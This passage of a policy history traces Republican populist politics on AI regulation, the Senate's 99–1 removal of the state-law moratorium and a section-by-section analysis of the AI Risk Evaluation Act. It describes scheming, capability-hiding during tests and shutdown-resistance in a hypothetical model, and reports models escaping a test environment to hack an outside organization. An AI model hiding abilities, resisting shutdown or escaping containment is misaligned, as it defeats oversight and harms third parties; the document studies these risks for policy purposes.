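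Hawley compared the executives to "robber barons" who befriend the government to escape accountability. In NPR's *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley discusses his mission to hold big tech accountable*, he welcomed any promise to stop censoring conservatives but said he did not trust the companies. He still wanted Americans to be able to sue them for taking personal data and for harming children. The companies could address the censorship complaint by changing their policies, as Meta did when it ended fact-checking in the United States, but Hawley's other complaints would have cost them more to resolve.

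The tech right also gained government posts. David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan joined him. The far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked Krishnan's appointment before the inauguration, and Transformer describes immigration as another cause of conflict between Sacks and Trump's base. So at this stage, populist anger at the new advisers had much more to do with foreign workers than with the safety of AI models.

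Vice President J. D. Vance set out the administration's position at an international summit in Paris on February 11. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Free-market critics had made the same argument against licensing, and Vance used it to oppose regulation in terms a populist could accept. He promised to keep AI free of ideological bias and to put American workers at the center of policy. Bannon shared the distrust of large companies but reached a different conclusion. In July he said he opposed "a completely unregulated AI" run by a few men, and he named Sacks as one of them.

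The populists also had some power inside the administration. Nguyen's Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes a struggle over the Copyright Office, which had drafted a report somewhat unfavorable to AI companies. Trump fired the office's head, apparently a victory for the tech right, but opponents of Big Tech then filled the vacant positions.

### The House clause

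Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticized the senators' letter to Meta in 2023, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, and Ted Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing two years earlier, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. In the House, the clause came from Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who quickly won over the party's leaders, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

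Guthrie's committee released the text on a Sunday night and took it up two days later. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The clause covered both existing and new laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 laws that the clause would probably override.

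Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, added that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate commerce (Fortune (2025)). This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but the clause did not contain one. It would have removed the state rules and left Congress to write federal rules later, which it might never have done.

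The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, among the best-known populists in the chamber, voted for it. On June 3 she wrote of the AI clause, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there" (Washington Examiner). She called the clause a violation of states' rights and said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. She promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. On June 5, while chairing a hearing on AI, she described the clause as "a pause for 10 years in federalism" (MeriTalk).

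The bill had passed the House by one vote, so party leaders had to take Greene's threat seriously. Her admission also suggests that House populists were not following the issue closely. The clause was only about 450 words long in a bill of some 940 pages, but committee Democrats had publicly attacked it as soon as it appeared, and Greene still missed it for three weeks.

### The Senate rewrite

Republicans were passing the budget bill through reconciliation, whose rules exclude provisions that affect spending or revenue only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify. A plain ban on state laws looked likely to fail that test, and even Moreno was unsure it would survive.

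Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version called it a "temporary pause" of ten years, and states that kept regulating AI would lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. The parliamentarian allowed this approach around June 21, but Cruz had to revise the text again. On June 27, she ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States. By then the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

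The final penalty was nominally small. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which California could easily have given up to keep its laws. But opponents feared that states could also lose their larger broadband grants, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators objected for this reason. Poorer rural states, many of which have Republican governments, would have found the money hardest to refuse. Bannon accused Cruz of making those states choose between protecting their people from AI and connecting them to the internet.

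### Opposition from the states and from parents

On June 27, seventeen Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the group. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) explains that many Republican-run states had passed AI laws and did not want to lose them. The governors cited laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that companies must disclose when customers are dealing with AI. They accepted that the country was competing with China but denied that it had to sacrifice people's health and safety to win. They also praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, which made it hard to dismiss them as disloyal.

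Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already warned that the clause would cancel laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that legislators from all 50 states opposed it too. One of them, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google for five years, calls a decade "a lifetime in technology" in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

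Parents whose children had died after online harm opposed the ban. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the ban.

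Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios supported the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic, however, lobbied against it, which reportedly annoyed the White House (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*).

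### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the ban's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice and is important to Nashville's music industry. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. She agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act in Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report that Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites.

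The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That same evening, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the provision. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI companies, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate by design. It concluded from the provision's grammar that the condition covered every law on the list, including the ones Blackburn wanted to save. Companies could probably also sue to block enforcement, so states would have to defend their laws in court even if this reading was wrong.

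R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text as merely naming more kinds of law that the ban would not affect. But the added condition was unnecessary if that was the text's only purpose. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups objected that states would have to prove that their laws met the condition.

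Whatever the condition meant, the compromise would still have blocked state laws that regulate AI models themselves. Blackburn had accepted that part.

### June 30 and July 1

On Monday morning the ban seemed to have enough votes. Mike Davis, the lawyer who runs the Article III Project, thought the compromise was worse than the original. He called Bannon at eight and asked for the first hour of his program, *War Room*. On the air, the two men attacked the compromise as "AI amnesty" and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she withdrew.

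Around six on the evening of 30 June, Bannon announced that Marsha Blackburn had abandoned her deal with Ted Cruz on the moratorium. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) gives her full statement. At about nine she filed an amendment to delete the whole moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined them.

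Trump could still have rescued the ban. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected a public statement at one in the morning. Davis says he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Trump did not make the statement, and Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that he never took a specific public position on the ban.

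The Senate voted shortly after four. Cruz had given up and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead, and Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and had played little part in the AI dispute.

People involved disagree about who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit, as did a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to the LawAI analysis and to the AI safety groups, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, that brought it to the attention of Senate leaders. Blackburn spoke of "problems with the language", which fits that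 account. The two explanations are compatible. The lawyers gave her a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon and Davis made leaving politically safer for her and defending the deal riskier for other Republicans.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

Monday night's count is the best guide to how many Republicans really opposed the ban. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky joined the 47 Democrats and allies to bring the votes against it to 50. An amendment fails on a tie, so Collins's vote, the 51st, made a majority. Transformer names one more rebel, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Of the 53 Republicans in the Senate, 52 voted to delete the clause, but only about five of them had openly opposed it while the result was in doubt.

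Neil Chilson, a free-market technology analyst, said afterward that Republican leaders had arranged the near-unanimous vote to reunite their party before final passage. He called the outcome "a really close win for opponents of the moratorium". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad to see the ban fail, quotes and accepts this account in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. Cruz's vote to remove the ban supports it, because he said that night the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

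The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, took the margin as proof that the ban was unpopular (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). This reading has some merit, because senators often vote for a losing cause when their supporters care about it, and Tillis was the only Republican who voted to keep the ban. The vote is good evidence that defending the technology companies had become embarrassing for a Republican without Trump's protection, though it is a poor guide to what those senators would do about a safety bill.

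The few Republicans who resisted early also had different motives. Hawley wanted to kill the proposal from the start because of the distrust of Big Tech he had voiced for years. Collins is not a populist. Paul distrusts Big Tech, as Hawley does, but he is a libertarian who opposes most federal regulation, so his vote is not evidence of support for testing or licensing.

Republicans outside Congress most often argued from federalism. That argument supports state laws on dangerous models, but a governor who believes in it may also resist a federal safety law that overrides state rules. Blackburn was not a strict federalist, since she said that Congress could not block state laws "until" it passed its own preemptive law on children's safety and privacy. She had briefly been willing to accept less.

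Child safety and the protection of musicians explain her behavior better. She took the deal when she believed it protected both and left after lawyers argued that it didn't. Cantwell also emphasized familiar consumer problems when she celebrated the result, including robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

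Thierer, who had supported the ban, thought "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was the deciding factor in its defeat. That animus probably did hold the ban's opponents together. Parents, songwriters and conservatives who felt censored had separate complaints, but Blackburn gave them a common opponent in Big Tech by grouping them as "kids, creators, and conservatives."

Fear of catastrophe from advanced AI played almost no part in the public debate. Mowshowitz heard almost nobody except the podcaster Joe Rogan raise it, although Greene's remark about what AI might become in ten years came close. Transformer predicted that a moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws like California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill on extreme risks from the largest models. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Blackburn accepted the compromise, which would have banned laws of that kind, and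 withdrew her support when she came to doubt its exemptions for other laws.

Republican senators had shown stronger signs of commitment to earlier measures. In 2022, AICOA, the antitrust bill on the largest platforms, had six Republican sponsors, who had endorsed detailed duties for specific companies, and Chuck Grassley claimed more than 20 Republican votes for it. The moratorium had about five early Republican opponents, none of whom had to say what the law on AI should be. Lindsey Graham, who had endorsed licensing in 2023, was not among them. By this standard, support for regulating the technology companies had not obviously grown among Republican senators since 2022, even though the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium and the full Senate never voted on AICOA.

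### Blocking a measure and passing one

The opponents of the ban needed 51 votes, and Democrats supplied 47 of them. An ordinary safety bill needs 60, so it would need 13 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it, about three times as many as the opponents of the ban had on Monday night. It would also need a committee vote, perhaps in Cruz's Commerce Committee, where the Senate had sent Hawley's 2023 bill on Section 230.

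Passing a new law also depends more on the White House than defeating the ban did. A bill's sponsors need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, while Davis needed him only to stay silent. Trump did so on a night when he wanted the budget bill finished by July 4 and had little reason to prolong a fight inside his party.

People also agree more easily when they only have to decide whether to delete a paragraph. Amba Kak, who co-directs a research group critical of the industry, said in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who campaigned against the ban, wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, with the rest left to the states. Cantwell wanted a national framework that would speed up American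 AI, and Bannon wanted controls on the men running the leading companies. Any bill would have forced them to choose among these aims.

Still, the defeat of the ban had practical value for AI safety. In June 2025, New York lawmakers were considering the RAISE Act, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models, and an industry group was urging them to withdraw it. The House clause would have made such a law unenforceable for a decade. Because populists and their allies got the clause removed, states could still regulate AI without waiting for a federal bill to win 60 votes in the Senate.

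Within days of the vote, Guthrie said he would look for another way to override state AI laws, and the White House later took up the cause.

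## The AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025

On September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its models and would owe at least $1 million a day. Unlike the one-page framework of 2023, the bill had full statutory language, and it listed loss of control among the risks to test for. But it left out the license that had been central to the framework, so the government could not keep a model off the market that testing showed to be dangerous.

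### The sponsors' reasons

Hawley introduced the bill as another measure against Big Tech. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, quotes him as saying that the risks from the companies' AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". He argued that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and that testing would leave Congress and the public better informed. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), he made the same point about American jobs on X.

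Blumenthal complained that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. He wanted a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

Neither senator's statement mentioned loss of control or superintelligence. Those subjects appeared only in the bill and the sponsors' memo, which Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quoted. The memo listed loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries as examples of what the program would study, and contrasted the bill with proposals for "a hands-off approach to AI". The sponsors seem to have thought that arguments about jobs and civil liberties would persuade more people.

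Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. He said that if Silicon Valley was right about AI surpassing human intelligence, Congress needed to "get serious about federal oversight".

### Which models and developers the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for its reporting rule, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as revoked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

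The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same process as a bill, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. This would protect small companies from a secretary who wanted to regulate them, but it would also make an outdated threshold hard to correct.

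A covered developer is any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system above the threshold for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The definition is broad enough to include a company that buys a large model, or one that downloads somebody else's model and heavily retrains it. It has no exception for foreign companies.

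Each covered developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the energy secretary whatever materials the program needed. These could include the system's code, training data, design details, and weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

Section 4(b) bans developers from deploying an advanced system unless they are meeting both duties. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including through open-source release. Anyone who breaks the ban or either duty "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", with no upper limit. The bill does not specify which official would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

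### The Energy Department's program

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. They would try to "jailbreak" each model, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules, using methods at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations.

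After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures. The department would use the data to recommend ways to contain dangerous models and to help prepare standards.

The Energy Department is a sensible choice. As Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out, it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience in national security research. It also already exists, so Congress would not have to create the new regulator that the 2023 framework called for.

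Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took the full 90 days to start the program, it would have at most 270 days to test models and write up the lessons. The plan would have to describe the test findings on weaponization, self-replication, deception and AI systems' ability to develop other AI systems. It would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding needed.

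The secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no expiry date, although the government could hardly punish a developer for failing to join a program that no longer existed.

Hawley and Blumenthal still supported licensing but had moved it into the plan. This reasonably addressed one weakness of their 2023 framework, which would have required licenses before anyone had decided what standards a model must meet. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the program's purpose as supplying Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". The disadvantage is that Congress would have to act twice, first to create the program and then to adopt its recommendations.

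### Participation without a passing grade

Several press accounts made the bill sound stricter than the text the senators introduced. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", and that the fines would apply while a model operated "without government clearance". Reason wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval". Biometric Update's otherwise careful account used the phrase "pre-market approvals".

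Section 4(b) forbids a person to deploy a system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) only requires developers to participate and hand over materials. Section 4(b) sets no safety criteria and requires no approval, so test results do not affect whether a release is lawful. MeriTalk correctly reported that developers would have to take part and submit information, and would pay a fine if they did not.

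Suppose Company A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, joins the program, and provides everything the department requests. The red team finds that the model conceals some of its abilities during tests, helps with an attack on a power grid, and tries to disable its shutdown mechanism. The department includes these findings in its formal report. Company A may still release the model the next day without paying a fine, because it has participated and provided the materials.

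The report might still deter Company A, because its executives would have a written federal warning that could look very bad in a lawsuit after an accident. But the bill does not require the department to publish individual reports, and much of the testing would be classified, so customers and victims might never learn of the warning. Congress would get an analysis of the test results in the yearly plan, probably too late to affect that release.

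Now suppose that Company B, with a similar model, refuses to join the program for 30 days. It owes at least $30 million because the refusal is itself a violation, even if the model is safe and has not been released. If it also releases the model during those 30 days, it breaks the deployment ban. The bill leaves unclear whether it would then owe a second fine for each day.

Company B might be able to afford a $30 million fine. AI companies' combined annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026). If Company B took in $10 billion a year, $30 million would be slightly more than one day's revenue, and a full year of minimum fines, $365 million, would be less than 4 percent of its annual revenue. At the minimum rate, a company that expected to earn more than $1 million a day from an early release could treat the fine as a business expense, although Biometric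 Update considered the penalty high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Fines well above the minimum, or the damage to the company's reputation from openly breaking a federal law, would be a stronger deterrent. For a university laboratory or a start-up that had retrained a large open model, $30 million could be ruinous.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, had a better argument for seeing the program as an approval system. Reason quotes him as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The department could not reject a model for failing a test, but the bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the department to finish its work. A hostile secretary could keep requesting documents and maintain that the developer was not yet in compliance. The developer could argue that it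 had been participating since the day it signed up and did not have to wait for any tests. A court would have to decide, and a company about to release a product might prefer to negotiate with the department.

Congress could close this gap fairly easily by defining participation as completing specified tests and giving the department, say, 60 days to carry them out. The bill would still not let the government stop a release, a power many AI safety advocates want. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would grant that power but also override state AI laws. S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so it would leave in place the state laws that Hawley helped protect in July.

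### Two agendas in the definitions

The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" combines the concerns of AI safety researchers with those of conservative populists and many Democrats. The safety concerns include loss-of-control scenarios, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior". Scheming means deceiving a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do or undermining attempts to shut it down. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

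Hawley left loss of control off his list of dangers in May 2023, but the bill he sponsored in 2025 defines it in detail. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The energy secretary would have to assess whether the tested systems could reach superintelligence and whether they posed "existential risks to humanity".

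Because the bill covered both unemployment and superintelligence, a senator worried about jobs could support it without believing in superintelligence, and a safety researcher could support it without sharing Hawley's dislike of large companies. The combination also made the program harder to run. A red team can test in a laboratory whether a model lies about its abilities, but whether the model will reduce wages in Missouri depends on how many employers adopt it and what they do with it. The department would need economists and years of employment data to answer that question, and the tests would contribute little.

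The definition of loss of control has seven alternatives, one of which is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 300 words after a user asks for 200 arguably fits. Only the last alternative mentions harm to humanity. Read literally, the definition would make loss of control a near certainty for every model on the market, so its likelihood would be useless for comparing them. The department could address this by ranking incidents by severity, but the bill does not require it to.

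The two agendas also meet in the bill's provision on superintelligence. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department could only propose these measures, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over anything. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* misread the bill when it claimed that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it judged adverse events probable enough.

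It was remarkable for a conservative Republican to list government ownership of an industry as an option. It also conflicts with the attack on "corporate liberalism" in Hawley's book, since nationalization would completely merge big business with the state. His willingness to consider it suggests either that he saw superintelligence as a serious emergency or that he meant the clause only as a threat to the companies. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favored the first interpretation and praised the clause as a sign that the bill's drafters were "taking superintelligence seriously". MIRI is a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

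### Money and the aging threshold

Coyle (2025), a commentator on chemical-facility security, points out in *Review* that the bill provides no new funding. This is a serious omission because experts able to attack a leading AI model command high salaries, and the department would also need secure computers to run the models on. It could borrow staff and machines from its national laboratories, but that would take resources from their other work. The plan due after 360 days could ask Congress for more money, but the money would come too late for the tests that the plan is supposed to draw on. An underfunded program could collect large amounts of sensitive material without being able to examine it properly.

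The growing number of covered models would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. It projected from past trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Even the lowest scenario had 61 models above the threshold by 2030, well within the program's seven years. The rule applied to one or two companies when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill, but it would eventually cover many ordinary products.

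The training threshold in S. 2938 could miss some dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. They can also let a model "think" longer when it answers a question, or have it try many times and choose the best result. *Beyond Training* estimates that a system using such methods might match a model trained with 10^26 operations after 10^24, a hundredth as much. The bill counts only the computation used in training, so that system would fall outside the program.

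Outsiders would also have trouble checking which models were covered. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put Grok-3 above the threshold, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was speculative and ranged from half the threshold to twice the threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies were increasingly withholding training details. A developer knows how much computation it has used, but the bill does not expressly require it to report the total unless the department asks.

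A compute threshold is still simple to apply, as Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023, but the procedure for changing it is flawed. A better bill would let the secretary raise the threshold to keep the program manageable and require congressional approval only for changes that brought in more developers.

### Handing over the weights

Coyle also objected that the bill does not restrict what the Energy Department may do with the information it collects. In his view, the department could share it voluntarily or be forced to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. His worry about forced release is probably exaggerated, because that law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information.

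Theft is a bigger danger. If several developers handed over their weights, the department would hold copies of many of the country's most advanced models, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them all by breaking into one place. Although Hawley and Blumenthal had rebuked Meta over the LLaMA leak, their bill contains no rules on where the department would store weights, who could see them, or when it would have to delete them.

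The department has experience guarding secrets, since it is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It could also avoid collecting many of the weights, because the bill lets it request them but does not require it to. Government testers could instead work on a developer's own computers. Congress could make that the default and require a special reason for taking a copy.

### Open-source release

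The bill deals with open models more clearly than the 2023 framework did. Publishing a model counts as deployment, so its developer must already be participating in the program, but may then publish the model whatever the tests have shown. Supporters of open-source AI could accept this rule because it forbids no model. For people worried about catastrophic misuse, it is the bill's weakest point, because a report of serious dangers could arrive too late to stop publication.

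The bill could also burden people who build on open models. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use would become a covered developer, and the bill does not explain how much retraining is substantial. The original developer's participation would not exempt them. An American start-up could therefore face the same duties and minimum fine as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the original model.

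Free-market critics made a similar complaint when Marsha Blackburn reused the testing program in her own draft. Free State Foundation (2026) argued that established developers might cope with her rules but that start-ups would suffer more. The objection is weaker against S. 2938, which requires information but no certificate or license. It would be stronger if the threshold stayed at 10^26 while large open models became common.

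Foreign models are another gap. The ban could legally apply to a Chinese company that published a model for American users, but the Energy Department would have no practical way to collect the fine or stop people from downloading the model. MIRI wanted the permanent plan to cover international agreements, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The bill mentions foreign adversaries only as possible users of AI weapons.

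### Models used only inside a company

A company can use its best model internally for months before selling it, for instance to write software or help build the next model. The deployment ban does not apply to this use because the model stays in the developer's custody. MIRI considered this a missed opportunity and wanted developers to disclose information before training a model and before using it internally.

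The bill is slightly stronger on this point than MIRI acknowledged. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and its duty to provide materials does not depend on deployment, so the secretary could ask about an internal model. But the secretary would first have to know that the model existed, and a company could argue that an unfinished model does not yet count as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Even if the department got the information and found a serious danger, it could not order the company to stop using the model.

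Events in 2026 showed the gap left by a rule that applies only when a model is released. A letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, published by Representative Casar's office, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a testing environment and hacked another organization, and says the company did not notice for months. Such a rule would not have applied, because the models were still being tested. Yet Hawley and Blumenthal cited attacks by rogue AI agents when they asked for a vote on their bill that September, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The attacks supported the case for government testing, and supported even more strongly the case for extending the bill to internal use.

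The bill also does not require incident reporting after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University told lawmakers that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update, and recommended a system for reporting harm as it occurs. Restoring the incident reporting from the 2023 framework would have helped the Energy Department learn which of its tests predicted real failures.

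The Senate referred S. 2938 to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no action after the referral.

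## Bills to make AI developers liable for harm, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and October 2026, Hawley backed four bills that would have courts punish AI companies or make them pay. None has become law. One would let people sue AI developers for harm. Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on that bill in September 2025, the same day he and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The other three dealt with chatbots that befriend children, the use of personal data and copyrighted works in training, and hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

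### Why populists favor lawsuits

Hawley had favored lawsuits since the May 2023 hearing, where he warned that companies capture the agencies that regulate them. The injured person brings the suit, and a jury of ordinary citizens usually decides the facts. Each jury is formed for one case, so a company can't build a long relationship with it as it can with an agency.

Blumenthal has more faith in regulators but came to a similar view. In a 2025 release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, he said consumers need their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

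Lawsuits also let a senator compare AI to an ordinary product, and voters can accept that comparison without having any opinion about superintelligence. Sheridan Express' *Hawley Bill Would Allow Americans to Sue AI Companies for Liability* (2025) quotes Hawley asking why the law should treat AI differently from a defective toy car that injures a child.

The approach appeals less to traditional Republicans, who spent decades trying to limit such lawsuits. Yet by September 2026 the Trump administration was praising liability too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks meant liability under existing law, which they preferred to new rules, whereas Hawley's bills rest on the view that existing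 law has gaps.

### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

State courts developed most American law on dangerous products. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm even if it was careful.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. Many courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at a reasonable cost. This test brings design-defect claims closer to negligence claims, because a claimant who identifies a safer design also shows what a careful company would have done. Under either theory, the claimant must prove that the carelessness or defect was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm.

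Judges developed product liability rules for physical goods, and it is unclear whether those rules apply to AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of its model product liability bill that the largest companies take advantage of this uncertainty. Courts have begun to address the question without new legislation from Congress. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, the court allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer to proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. The ruling did not decide whether the company was responsible.

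### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, would define AI systems as products. It has no compute threshold, and its definition covers any software that uses algorithms to make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That probably includes a bank's credit-scoring program as well as the most capable models.

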